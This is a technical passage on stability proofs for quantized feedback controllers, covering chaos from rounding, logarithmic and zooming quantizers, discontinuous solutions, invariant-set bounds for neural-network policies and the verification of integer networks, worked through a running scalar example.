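The observation is older still. According to Fu and Xie (2005), in *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control*, Kalman pointed out in 1956 that a stabilizing controller, once quantized to finitely many levels, produces limit cycles and chaotic behaviour. A limit cycle is a trajectory that repeats itself, and the running example has infinitely many repeating trajectories. For every whole number k from 10 upwards, the starting state

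x = 0.2/(1.2ᵏ + 1)

arrives at −x after k steps and is back at x after 2k. With k = 10, the state starts at 0.0278 and repeats every 20 steps.

None of these cycles attracts nearby trajectories. As long as two nearby states are in the same policy cell, they receive the same action, and the plant multiplies the distance between them by 1.2 at each step. Over one pass through the 20-step cycle, a small deviation grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The trajectories stay in a bounded interval but keep separating from one another, a combination characteristic of chaos.

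A plant that doubles its state shows this most clearly. The unrounded policy u = −2x would bring it to zero in a single step. Rounding the action to whole numbers gives

x⁺ = 2x − round(2x).

The state after each step is the rounding error, so |x| is at most 1/2 from the first step onwards. Within that range the loop is unpredictable. Starting from 0.1, the state goes to 0.2, 0.4, −0.2, −0.4 and back to 0.2. Starting from 0.101, it follows almost the same path at first, but after seven steps the two states are −0.2 and −0.072, and after nine they are 0.2 and −0.288.

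Mathematicians call this system the doubling map. If we add 1 to negative states and write every state in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃…, each step of the loop deletes the first digit and shifts the others one place left. The state after 20 steps therefore depends only on the starting state's digits from the 21st onwards, so knowing the first 20 gives no information about it.

Simulation wrongly shows the loop converging to zero from 0.1, when the true trajectory cycles forever. Standard double-precision arithmetic stores 0.1 as a whole number divided by 2⁵⁵, which has only 55 binary digits. The loop deletes one digit per step, so after 55 steps the simulated state is exactly zero and stays there.

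This kind of chaos does little harm to safety, since the bound |x| ≤ 1/2 has a one-line proof. But it rules out a certificate that predicts where in the interval the state will be.

### The price of few levels

Chaos can reduce the number of levels a controller needs. *Stabilizing quantized feedback with minimal information flow*, by Fagnani and Zampieri, compares memoryless policies with finitely many cells for driving the undisturbed plant x⁺ = ax + u from a starting interval into a target interval C times shorter. The table applies their analysis to a = 3 and C = 1,000.

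| Strategy | Policy cells | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced levels, approximating u = −3x | 3,000 | 1 |
| Levels spaced in proportion to the state, so that it at least halves each step | 45 | at most 10 |
| Chaotic motion until the state happens to hit the target | a handful, whatever C is | of the order of 1,000 on average |

In the chaotic strategy, coarse actions keep the state moving about the starting interval, and a few finer ones hold it once it lands in the target. This works for almost every starting state, but the exceptions include states on unstable cycles that never reach the target. *A symbolic approach to performance analysis of quantized feedback systems* proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for |a| > 2. If the number of cells grows no faster than the logarithm of C, the expected time must grow at least as fast as that logarithm.

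This suggests that a quantized network with a low bit width can still keep the loop practically stable. The loop may take longer to settle, however, and a test that measures only the final error would not detect this.

### Levels that crowd near zero

Convergence to zero needs actions that become arbitrarily small as the state does. A *logarithmic quantizer* provides them by spacing its levels in a constant ratio instead of at a constant distance. Its levels are 0 and

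±u₀ρⁱ  for every whole number i, positive or negative,

with ρ between 0 and 1. The rounding error is then proportional to the input:

|Q(v) − v| ≤ δ·|v|,  δ = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

In the running example with ρ = 1/3, the levels are …, 0.022, 0.067, 0.2, 0.6, 1.8, … . Then δ = 1/2, and the policy's action is −0.7x times a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Without disturbance, the next state is between 0.15x and 0.85x, so the deviation shrinks by at least 15% at every step and converges to zero.

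The ratio can be much coarser. For a scalar plant with growth factor a > 1 and an action close to −κx, the next state is smaller than the present one at both extremes of the error if

a − κ(1 − δ) < 1  and  a − κ(1 + δ) > −1.

Some κ satisfies both conditions exactly when δ < 1/a, which is equivalent to ρ > (a − 1)/(a + 1). With a = 1.2, neighbouring levels may differ by almost a factor of 11. *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* (Elia and Mitter, 2001) proves that this kind of spacing is the coarsest possible for single-input linear plants when stability must be proved with a quadratic Lyapunov function. The coarsest ratio between levels depends only on the plant's unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which its unstable modes grow per step.

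A real device cannot meet one condition, the infinite number of levels near zero. Fu and Xie note that with finitely many levels, the loop has only practical stability, meaning that the state settles into a small limit cycle if it starts within a limited region. Floating-point numbers come close to the ideal because the gaps between them shrink as the numbers do, down to the smallest exponent. Integer formats lack this advantage because their levels are evenly spaced.

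### Levels that change over time

Brockett and Liberzon keep the number of quantization levels fixed and adjust the step μ between them while the loop runs. At first the state may lie beyond the largest level, so the controller applies no action and increases μ faster than the state can grow, until the reading no longer saturates. It then applies linear feedback to the rounded state. Once the state has had time to settle into a smaller region, the controller reduces μ by a fixed factor and repeats the feedback step.

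A similar scheme works in the running example with only three actions, −Δ, 0 and Δ. The loop settles in the region |x| ≤ 6Δ/7. If the controller halves Δ once the state is in this region, |x| is at most 12/7 of the new Δ, and the unrounded action is at most 1.2 times the new Δ in magnitude, so it still rounds to one of the three actions. Two time steps later, |x| is again at most 6/7 of the new Δ. The controller can therefore halve Δ every two time steps, which lowers the bound on |x| from 0.171 to 0.00017 after 20 time steps.

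In general, linear feedback must be able to stabilize the plant, and the quantizer must have enough levels that the region in which the state settles fits into the unsaturated range after each reduction of the scale μ. Brockett and Liberzon also give a scheme that needs only three levels per state variable. In discrete time, this scheme also requires that the plant not be too unstable. For a scalar plant, this is because each reading cuts the interval of possible states to a third of its length and the plant stretches it again before the next reading, so the interval shrinks only if the plant stretches it less than threefold. The scale μ must range over infinitely many values. If it has a smallest value, only practical stability remains.

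The minimum number of levels is even smaller. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) shows that ⌊a⌋ + 1 levels are necessary and sufficient for a scalar plant with growth factor a, if stability means that the average of some power of |x| stays bounded. For a = 1.2, a quantizer that zooms in and out can stabilize the plant with two levels, or one bit per step.

The impossibility results concern quantizers with a fixed step, so these designs do not contradict them. But the controller must store its current scale, so it is no longer a static map from state to action. A quantized network with a fixed scale has no such memory, so a program around it would have to store the scale.

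Disturbances set another limit. With |w| up to 0.05, even an unrounded controller cannot hold the running example at zero, and a quantizer that has zoomed in too far will saturate at the next large disturbance. Liberzon and Nesic (2007) designed zooming strategies that achieve *input-to-state stability*, meaning the effect of the starting state dies out and the remaining deviation is bounded in terms of the disturbance. They found that a version that samples the state at intervals needs a further modification to handle disturbances.

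### Continuous time

The continuous-time loop ẋ = x + Q(−2x) has no solution in the ordinary sense once the state reaches its first threshold, at 0.05. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) surveys alternative notions of solution.

The most common, due to Filippov, replaces the single velocity f(x) by a set of permitted velocities:

F(x) = ⋂ co f(B(x, r) \ N),

where the intersection runs over every radius r > 0 and every set N of zero volume. B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and co takes all averages of the velocities found there, together with their limits. In words, F(x) contains every average of the velocities that occur arbitrarily close to x, and it ignores exceptional values on sets too thin to have volume. A *Filippov solution* is a continuous path (more precisely, an absolutely continuous one) whose velocity lies in F(x) at almost every moment. Such solutions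 exist whenever f is measurable and locally bounded, as it is for a quantized policy on a plant with continuous dynamics. They still need not be unique.

A *Krasovskii solution* uses the same construction without removing N. Suppose the velocity is 1 everywhere except at x = 0, where it is 0. A Filippov solution passes straight through zero, while a Krasovskii solution may also stop there. The two definitions agree for a quantizer that assigns each threshold to one of its two neighbouring levels.

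At x = 0.05 the permitted velocities run from −0.15, the rate just above the threshold, to 0.05, the rate just below it. This range includes zero, so the Filippov solution rests at 0.05 rather than at the loop's target. Resting there corresponds to an action of 0 for three quarters of the time and −0.2 for the rest.

With more than one state variable, the state can also move along a threshold, which is called a *sliding motion*. In one of Cortés's examples, a robot in a square room always moves directly away from the nearest wall, so it has four possible velocities, one per wall. On a diagonal, two walls are equally near, and the motion on either side leads back to the diagonal. The Filippov solution follows the diagonal to the centre of the room, in a direction that none of the four velocities produces by itself.

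A digital controller avoids the problem by holding each action between samples, and Cortés calls the resulting path a *sample-and-hold solution*. It exists if the plant's dynamics are continuous in the state for each fixed action, however the policy jumps. With a sample every 0.01 time units, the state near 0.05 rises by about 0.0005 in three intervals out of four and falls by 0.0015 in the fourth. The Filippov solution is the limit of this jitter as sampling becomes infinitely fast. Holding also turns the plant ẋ = x + u into

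x⁺ = eʰx + (eʰ − 1)u,

where h is the time between samples, so the discrete-time analysis applies. A hold of 0.182 time units gives the growth factor of 1.2 in the running example.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that most verification methods for neural controllers assume a fixed sampling period. Faster sampling usually improves control but makes verification harder, because there are more steps in the same time and the approximation errors accumulate. To verify a controller that acts continuously, the paper replaces the network with local linear models, each with an uncertainty band that contains the network's output. Such a band could also contain a jump caused by rounding if it is at least one quantizer step wide.

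*Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (Petri, Scheres and colleagues, 2025) also proves practical stability, in this case for controllers built from spiking neurons. These controllers act through pulses of fixed size and can vary only their timing. The paper bounds the distance between this loop and an ideal continuous one, and a designer can tighten the bound by adjusting the pulse size and the firing threshold. The paper also proves that the neurons never fire infinitely often in a finite time.

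### Plants that need a discontinuous policy

The jumps discussed so far only do harm, but for some plants, every stabilizing static policy must jump. Cortés restates Brockett's 1983 necessary condition for stabilization by a continuous policy. Let ẋ = f(x, u), with f continuous and f(0, 0) = 0. If a continuous policy u = π(x) makes the origin asymptotically stable, then small states and small actions together must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity.

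The standard counterexample is the *nonholonomic integrator*:

ẋ₁ = u₁,  ẋ₂ = u₂,  ẋ₃ = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

Moving in the third direction alone requires ẋ₁ = ẋ₂ = 0, hence u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes ẋ₃ = 0 as well. The plant therefore cannot have velocity (0, 0, ε) for any nonzero ε, so no continuous static policy can stabilize it. Yet it can be steered from any state to any other, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by going back and forth. Every Lipschitz policy is continuous, so a certification method that requires a Lipschitz policy rejects every static policy that could stabilize this plant. The condition does not apply to continuous policies that also depend on time.

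Brockett's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Cortés describes a cart that satisfies it and still has no continuous stabilizing policy:

ẋ₁ = (x₁² − x₂²)u,  ẋ₂ = 2x₁x₂u.

The cart can move only forwards or backwards along circles that touch the horizontal axis at the origin. The policy outputs u = 1 to the left of the vertical axis, u = −1 to the right, and either value on the axis itself, so the cart takes the shorter way round its circle to the origin. A single bit is enough for full asymptotic stability here because the cart, unlike the running example, does not drift away from its target when the action is slightly wrong or absent.

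Whether the policy works depends on how solutions are defined. On the vertical axis the velocities for u = 1 and u = −1 are opposite and average to zero, so a Filippov solution may stay on the axis forever, while a sample-and-hold controller picks one action and moves the state off it. For plants such as the nonholonomic integrator, Brockett's condition rules out even discontinuous stabilizing policies under Filippov's definition, but not under sample-and-hold. Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved in 1997 that a stabilizing policy exists in the sample-and-hold sense exactly when every starting state can be steered to the origin, and states near the origin can be steered there without large excursions. Under such a policy, the state comes within any chosen distance of the origin and stays there, provided the controller samples fast enough for that distance. The policy may need infinitely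 many different actions.

Obstacles also make jumps necessary. If a locally Lipschitz loop has an asymptotically stable equilibrium, the set of states that converge to it cannot have holes, by a theorem that Cortés attributes to Milnor. The free space around a pillar has a hole, so a continuous policy that sends a robot past the pillar on the left from some positions and on the right from others must leave some positions in between from which the robot never reaches its goal.

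## Invariant sets from bounds on the policy's range

The running example never settles at zero, but it stays close to it. To prove this, we only need to know the largest action the policy can produce over a given range of measurements, which is less information than a Lipschitz constant or a gain provides. Quantized policies also have such a maximum. Wang and colleagues based their Theorem 1 on it. At the time, the tools for computing it were mainly used to prove that no small change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it.

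### From a range to an invariant set

The plant is the stable one of Lemma 1, starting at zero:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + B_w·w + B_δ·δ

y = Cx + D_w·w

α = C_α·x + D_αu·u + D_αw·w.

The policy u = π(y) has no memory, but the modelling error, which maps α to δ, may have some. A policy that reads its last few measurements is still covered if the state vector stores them. Neither u nor δ affects the measurement taken at the same moment. The limit |w| ≤ w_max and the inequalities below hold entry by entry, so each measurement and each action has its own limit.

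Let H_yu be the matrix of worst-case amplifications from u to y. Each entry adds up, over all later time steps, the absolute response of one measurement to a single unit pulse in one action. With one action and one measurement it equals the factor G_yu of Lemma 1, which is 2 for the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u. The other pairs of letters work the same way. Theorem 1 asks for limits y_max, u_max, α_max and δ_max that meet these conditions:

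1. |π(y)| ≤ u_max for every y with |y| ≤ y_max.
2. If |α| has never exceeded α_max, then |δ| ≤ δ_max.
3. H_yw·w_max + H_yu·u_max + H_yδ·δ_max ≤ y_max, and H_αw·w_max + H_αu·u_max + H_αδ·δ_max ≤ α_max.

All four signals then stay within their limits for ever, and the state satisfies

|x| ≤ H_xw·w_max + H_xu·u_max + H_xδ·δ_max.

The conditions look circular, because the limit on y relies on the limit on u, which relies on the limit on y. Induction over time breaks the circle:

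1. At the first step the plant is at rest, so the measurement is just D_w·w. Since H_yw includes this immediate response, |y| ≤ y_max.
2. Condition 1 now limits u, condition 3 limits α, and condition 2 limits δ.
3. Suppose all four signals have respected their limits before time T. The measurement at time T is a sum of responses to earlier actions, earlier modelling errors and the disturbances up to time T. If every term takes its largest possible size, the total is the left-hand side of condition 3, so |y| ≤ y_max at time T as well.
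4. The limits on u, α and δ at time T follow as they did at the first step.

Wang and colleagues call the box of signals within these limits an invariant set. In terms of states, this set consists of those the linear plant can reach from zero while its inputs stay within their limits. It is generally smaller than the box |x| ≤ x_max that the theorem reports. For example, a plant that rotates its state while shrinking it can move a corner of the box outside it, but no trajectory from zero reaches that corner.

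Only condition 1 involves the policy, and it doesn't compare the actions at different measurements. Consider x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.05 and a policy that outputs only −0.2 or 0.2. This policy has no finite gain, but its output stays within ±0.2 over any box, so the theorem gives |x| ≤ 2 × (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.5. The same bound would hold if the policy chose between the two actions at random, because the bound uses only the size of the action and not its direction. A plant that is stable without control can be bounded without knowing the direction.

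### Comparison with the small-gain lemma

According to Theorem 2, whenever the conditions of Lemma 1 hold, limits exist that satisfy Theorem 1. Without a modelling error, the proof is a single substitution. Take the bound that Lemma 1 proves, y_max = G_yw·w_max/(1 − g_π·G_yu), and set u_max = g_π·y_max. The gain bound is then condition 1, and

G_yw·w_max + G_yu·g_π·y_max = y_max

is condition 3 with equality. Although Wang and colleagues state the result for Lipschitz policies, the substitution uses only the gain, so it also covers a quantizer with a dead zone.

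The converse fails. A gain has to hold at every input size up to y_max, so the edge of the dead zone can determine its value, while Theorem 1 needs only the largest action over the whole range. Lemma 1 also reduces each plant matrix to its largest row sum, while Theorem 1 uses the individual entries. If the plant has one very sensitive measurement, Lemma 1 therefore treats all the others as equally sensitive.

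### Unstable plants

For an unstable plant the sums in H are infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore split the policy as they do for Lemma 1,

π(y) = K₀·y + π₀(y)

and move K₀ into the plant, whose matrix becomes A + BK₀C. The theorem then treats the residual π₀ as the policy. With the slope at zero as K₀, which a dead zone makes 0, their Lemma 2 correctly concludes that the state x = 0 is an unstable equilibrium of the running example.

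Their alternative is to fit a line over a whole region. Some certification tools enclose a network between linear functions:

K_L·y + b_L ≤ π(y) ≤ K_U·y + b_U  for |y| ≤ y_ref,

and K₀ is the average of K_L and K_U. This works well for a network with a rounded output. Rounding moves the output by at most half a step, so it shifts the two lines apart by Δ/2 each and leaves their slopes alone. In the running example both slopes are −0.7 and the offsets are ±0.1, which leads back to the split used for Lemma 1:

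x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w,  e = Q(−0.7x) + 0.7x,  |e| ≤ 0.1.

The quantizer is now treated as a second bounded disturbance, twice as large as w. This step does not require a stable equilibrium, but it does require a matrix K₀ that stabilizes the plant. Finding K₀ can be computationally intractable in the worst case when the measurements omit part of the state.

### Passing bounds through a quantizer

Bound propagation must compute the range of Q(v) from a range of v. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if v lies between l and h, Q(v) lies between Q(l) and Q(h). *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves this endpoint rule for every increasing function. The bounds are tight here because Q attains both of them. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) applies the rule to the roundings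 inside an integer network and trains the network on the resulting bounds.

The endpoint rule gives loose bounds on a residual. Suppose |x| ≤ 0.3. The neuron's output is between −0.21 and 0.21, so the rounded action is between −0.2 and 0.2, and adding 0.7x gives a range of ±0.41 for e. The true range is ±0.1, because Q(−0.7x) and 0.7x nearly cancel. With ±0.41, the theorem would require |x| ≤ 2 × (0.41 + 0.05) = 0.92, which is larger than the assumed range of 0.3. Larger starting ranges fail too.

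Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem. Interval analysis treats a variable that appears twice in a formula as two independent variables. In one of their examples, two algebraically equal expressions receive upper bounds of 0 and 1.5. The proof needs an upper bound of at most 0, so it succeeds with the first expression and fails with the second.

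To keep the cancellation, a tool can enclose the quantizer between two lines parallel to the identity:

v − Δ/2 ≤ Q(v) ≤ v + Δ/2.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) added rounding to the verification tool Marabou in this form. The two occurrences of 0.7x now cancel exactly, which gives the residual's bound of 0.1.

Neither enclosure is the tightest. If v lies between 0.04 and 0.16 and the step is 0.2, the only jump is at 0.1. At v = 0.04 the quantizer outputs exactly 0, but the parallel lines allow any output from −0.06 to 0.14, and the endpoint rule allows 0 to 0.2. The smallest convex region containing this part of the quantizer's graph is a parallelogram with corners at (0.04, 0), (0.1, 0.2), (0.16, 0.2) and (0.1, 0), which gives the exact output at both ends of the range. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) derives such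 optimal linear bounds for quantizers that also saturate. Tighter enclosures matter most when rounding also happens between the layers, where errors can build up.

### The running example

The stabilized loop amplifies a persistent push by a factor of 2, so

|x| ≤ 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3.

The interval |x| ≤ 0.3 is invariant because the next state from any point in it has magnitude at most 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.3. Without the quantizer, the same argument gives the invariant interval |x| ≤ 0.1, so rounding triples the bound.

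The starting state need not be zero. From a state x₀ outside the interval, the same inequality gives

|xₜ| ≤ 0.3 + 0.5ᵗ·(|x₀| − 0.3),

so every trajectory eventually enters any interval slightly larger than ±0.3 and stays there. This is practical stability, with a rate. Inside the interval the unrounded action never exceeds 0.21, so the policy uses only the actions −0.2, 0 and 0.2. A quantizer with just these three levels would have the same invariant set, though trajectories from far away could then escape. A quantizer without a dead zone, with levels at ±0.1, ±0.3 and so on, also has a rounding error of at most 0.1 and therefore the same bound of 0.3, even though its gain is infinite.

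If the sensor rounds its reading and the policy's output is not rounded, the policy multiplies the rounding error by its slope, −0.7. With a sensor step of 0.2, the reading is off by at most 0.1 and the action by at most 0.07, so the bound is 2 × (0.07 + 0.05) = 0.24.

An engineer can also run the calculation backwards to choose a quantizer. For an output step Δ the bound is

2 × (Δ/2 + 0.05) = Δ + 0.1,

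so keeping |x| within 0.25 requires a step of at most 0.15. In general, with one action, one state limit x_lim and no modelling error, the largest permitted step is

Δ = 2·(x_lim − H_xw·w_max)/H_xu.

This step is sufficient but not necessary. The real loop with a step of 0.2 never exceeds 0.221, and steps up to 0.233 would keep it within 0.25. The proof overestimates because it combines the largest state with the largest rounding error, but the error approaches 0.1 just below x = 1/7, at the edge of the dead zone, and is only 0.01 at x = 0.3.

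Choosing a different linear part can recover much of the loss. With K₀ = −1, the stabilized plant is x⁺ = 0.2x + π₀ + w, which amplifies pushes by a factor of only 1.25. The residual Q(−0.7x) + x is larger than before, up to 1/7 in the relevant range, but the bound falls to 0.241. With K₀ = −1.2, the linear part cancels the plant and the bound becomes 0.221, the best possible. These improvements require a tool that uses the threshold locations. With only the half-step enclosure, all three choices of K₀ give a bound of 0.3.

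Engineers make similar error budgets for model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate such a controller. The paper first sets a limit on the imitation error, then treats the error as a disturbance on the action and designs the original controller to tolerate it. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant for the plant's dynamics but not for the network. The guarantees would therefore also hold for a rounded network if its imitation error plus half a quantizer step stayed within the limit. *Safety and Security* (2026) studies an encrypted predictive controller, and its stability proof likewise treats the rounding of the state and of the action as bounded errors.

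### Searching for the limits

Wang and colleagues find suitable limits by trial and enlargement. Their Algorithm 1 assumes that each entry of δ is at most a fixed combination of the entries of |α|, written |δ| ≤ Γ|α| with a non-negative matrix Γ. For an unstable plant, it also takes a stabilizing matrix as a default for K₀. It starts with the trial limits y_ref = 0 and α_ref = 0 and then repeats these steps:

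1. Run a certification tool on the policy over |y| ≤ y_ref, which returns a linear part K₀ and bounds on the residual and on the full action.
2. Compute the amplification matrices for the stabilized plant, and set δ_max = Γ·α_ref.
3. Insert these bounds into the left-hand sides of condition 3 to obtain new limits on y and α, along with a limit on x.
4. If the state, measurement or action limit exceeds what the user allows, stop and report failure.
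5. If the new limits on y and α are no larger than the trial limits, stop and report success.
6. Otherwise enlarge the trial limits to the new ones plus one part in a million, and start again.

The algorithm gives up after 200 passes. On the running example with K₀ = −0.7 and exact bounds on the residual, it needs four:

| Pass | Trial range of x | Largest rounding error | New limit on x |
|---|---|---|---|
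| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | ±0.1 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 3 | ±0.24 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | ±0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The default for K₀ matters on the second pass because the policy outputs zero throughout the trial range. A line fitted to it would have slope 0 and leave the plant unstable.

If the user allowed only |x| ≤ 0.25, the algorithm would fail on the third pass, even though the loop is safe. When K₀ stays fixed and a wider trial range never yields a smaller bound, no larger trial range would have prevented such a failure, because the trial limits grow towards the smallest ones that satisfy the theorem and overshoot them by at most the tiny enlargement.

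### The cart and pole

The policy in the main cart-and-pole experiment was a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. Many policies that earned a perfect reward in training became unstable in longer simulations, so Wang and colleagues changed the reward to penalize deviations and large actions. The disturbance was an error in the measured pole angle, and the requirement was a limit on the true angle. The policy in this first experiment was continuous, which allowed a comparison with Lemma 1.

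For an allowed deviation of 0.7 degrees (50 units of 0.014 degrees), Algorithm 1 certified measurement errors up to 5.3 times as large as Lemma 1 could. Lemma 1 could not certify errors above one unit, however large the allowed deviation, even though its sampled Lipschitz constant gave it an advantage.

To see how much of the remaining margin was real, they constructed a bad disturbance from the plant's responses. To push the state as far as possible at time T, the formula gives the disturbance at each earlier time t the sign of its eventual effect:

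w(t) = w_max · sign(response of x after T − t steps).

With measurement errors of 5 units, this formula produced the sequence that drove the pole to 31.4 units, whereas random errors had driven it to only 5.2. The formula ignores the residual policy, so it may not find the worst case. The certificate for errors of 5.3 units also covers errors of 5, so the worst case lies between 31.4 and 50 units. Below one unit, the certified and attained deviations coincide in the plot, so the certificate is tight there.

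In the running example, every response is positive, and the formula gives a constant push of 0.05. This push takes the state towards 0.1 without rounding, but with rounding it takes the state from zero to 0.219 in 14 steps, almost the true maximum of 0.221.

Wang and colleagues also certified the policy on a model learned from data. They ran episodes of 30 steps with random actions on the nonlinear simulator and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data and took the largest change in each matrix entry as the modelling error. With 100 episodes, the certified region was very close to the one for the true linearized model. The theorem's guarantee depends on this error bound being valid. Resampling measures how much the fit varies with the data, and they say only that the bound holds with high probability in practice. The bound guarantees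 nothing about nonlinear behaviour at angles that were not reached in the episodes.

For the quantized case, they rounded the network's output to discrete levels, and Algorithm 1 again certified a region, which they plot. But the text does not give the number of levels, the step size, or a certified disturbance for this policy. The experiment therefore confirms that the method runs on a policy with jumps, but does not measure how much the rounding weakens the guarantee. Repeating it with several step sizes would show whether this loss grows in proportion to the step, as it does in the running example.

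### Where the method falls short

Theorem 1 proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little under a persistent disturbance, since even a stable loop then keeps a nonzero deviation. Their argument holds while the disturbance lasts. Once it stops, the unrounded loop in the running example returns to zero, but the bound for the rounded loop falls only from 0.3 to 0.2. A better proof could lower that bound but not bring it to zero, because the rounded loop keeps moving.

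The nominal plant must also be linear, and any nonlinearity has to fit within the modelling error. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid this restriction and also prove convergence. They trained a controller and its certificate for a drone model with ten state variables in under ten minutes. But they apply bound propagation to the derivative of the closed loop, which requires a differentiable policy, because the derivative would not capture the jumps in a rounded policy.

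Finally, boxes can be loose because they allow every state variable to reach its limit at the same time, even if large positions always come with small velocities. The sums in H also allow the rounding error to take its worst sign at every step. The running example would stay at 0.3 only if the error stayed at 0.1 forever, but an error near 0.1 occurs only near x = 1/7. Removing this slack requires following the state through the individual policy cells.

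### Sector bounds and convergence

The half-step bound cannot prove convergence, because it allows the same error at zero as anywhere else. A logarithmic quantizer's error shrinks with its input, and Fu and Xie turn this into a proof by writing the quantizer as a varying gain:

Q(v) = (1 + ε)·v,  |ε| ≤ δ,

where δ now stands for the largest relative rounding error. The quantizer's graph lies in the sector between the lines of slope 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With a linear policy u = Kx and no disturbance, the loop is

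x⁺ = [A + (1 + ε)BK]·x,

with an ε that may change at every step. If some quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx falls for every permitted ε, the state converges to zero. The next value of V is a convex function of ε, so it is enough to check ε = −δ and ε = δ. In the running example with ρ = 1/3, the state shrinks at least to 0.85 of its size, so with V = x² each step leaves at most 72% of V.

Fu and Xie proved that replacing the specific staircase with the whole sector loses no precision when V is quadratic, although such a replacement usually loses some. Suppose V falls at every nonzero state of the quantized loop, and take any direction in which Kx is not zero. As the state moves outwards along that direction, the quantizer's input crosses one quantization interval after another, and the relative error takes every value between −δ and δ. For any such value ε, V falls at a state where the error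 equals ε. Scaling that state by a factor c while holding ε fixed multiplies both V(x) and V(x⁺) by c², so V falls for this ε along the whole direction. The quantized loop therefore passes the quadratic test exactly when the entire sector does.

Fu and Xie use this equivalence to show that the largest relative error a single-input plant tolerates is one divided by the product of the magnitudes of its unstable eigenvalues. A plant with unstable eigenvalues 1.2 and 1.5 tolerates any relative error δ below 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If the controller can measure only part of the state but can reconstruct the rest, its action can be rounded just as coarsely. Rounding the measurements instead generally requires finer levels. These limits apply to quadratic Lyapunov functions. *On the absolute stability approach to quantized feedback control* (2010) derives generally less conservative tests from another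 family of Lyapunov functions.

A disturbance removes much of the logarithmic quantizer's advantage. The logarithmic loop satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 0.85|x| + w_max, which gives a bound of w_max/0.15 on |x|, compared with 0.2 + 2·w_max for the uniform quantizer with a step of 0.2.

| Largest disturbance | No rounding | Uniform, step 0.2 | Logarithmic, ρ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
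| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The certified bound for the logarithmic quantizer is slightly worse at the example's usual disturbance, but it is the tighter of the two when the disturbance is below about 0.043.

With several inputs, each quantizer has its own ε. In *Data-Driven Superstabilization of Linear Systems under Quantization*, Miller, Zheng and colleagues (2023) require the largest entry of the state to shrink by a fixed factor at every step, so that boxes around zero shrink too. This condition is stricter than ordinary stability, but a linear program can check it at the extreme combinations of rounding errors. They apply it to plants known only from rounded data. If a next state is recorded as lying between 0.3 and 0.4, every plant matrix that would have put it elsewhere is ruled out. The resulting controller stabilizes all the plants that remain. Unlike an error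 bound from resampling, this set of remaining plants is certain to contain the true one if the plant is linear and the recorded intervals are correct. The most direct version of the program grows exponentially with the number of states and inputs, while a more conservative version grows exponentially only with the number of inputs.

*Self-triggered Stabilization of Contracting Systems under Quantization* (2023) proves convergence to zero under logarithmic quantization for a class of nonlinear plants whose trajectories approach one another. Its controller computes the next sampling time from the rounded state, and the proof rules out infinitely many samples in a finite time.

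A sector bound applies to a neural policy only if the network itself lies in a sector. In the running example, suppose the unrounded action is −κx, where κ may depend on x. The logarithmic quantizer with δ = 1/2 multiplies κ by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and the state shrinks whenever the product stays between 0.2 and 2.2. Any network whose κ stays between 0.41 and 1.46 therefore makes the state converge to zero. A network that outputs a nonzero action at x = 0 lies in no such sector, and adding a logarithmic quantizer to it cannot make the state converge to zero.

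*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) computes local sectors for networks without bias terms by passing linear bounds through the layers. For plants with several state variables, stability at every fixed gain in a sector does not generally imply stability for a nonlinear policy in that sector. The paper therefore considers only *positive* systems, whose state variables never become negative, because checking the two edges of the sector is enough for them. Its theorem assumes a locally Lipschitz policy so that the differential equation has a unique solution. A discrete-time version would not need this assumption and could allow a quantizer.

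## Verifying the quantized network itself

The loop-level proofs so far assume some fact about the policy, such as its largest action over a range of measurements or a pair of lines that enclose it. A line of algebra gives that fact for the single neuron of the running example, but for an integer network with several layers, a program has to compute it by analyzing the network that the device actually runs.

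### Why the real-valued network is the wrong object

Most verification tools treat a network's numbers as real numbers. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) checked how often the verdicts of such a tool hold for rounded versions of the same network. The network had 890 neurons and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the rounded versions used between 6 and 10 bits. An image counts as robust if the network labels it correctly and no change of up to one or two brightness levels per pixel alters the label. The table compares the real-valued verdicts with exact verdicts for the rounded networks on 244 test images.

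| Bits | Accuracy of the rounded network | Images wrongly declared robust | Images wrongly declared vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |

Most of the errors in the 6-bit row, which looks worst, come from lost accuracy. That network mislabels more than a quarter of the unperturbed images, which an ordinary test would reveal. The 7-bit row is more worrying because the network still looks accurate in a test, while the real-valued analysis gives 16 of the 244 images a false guarantee.

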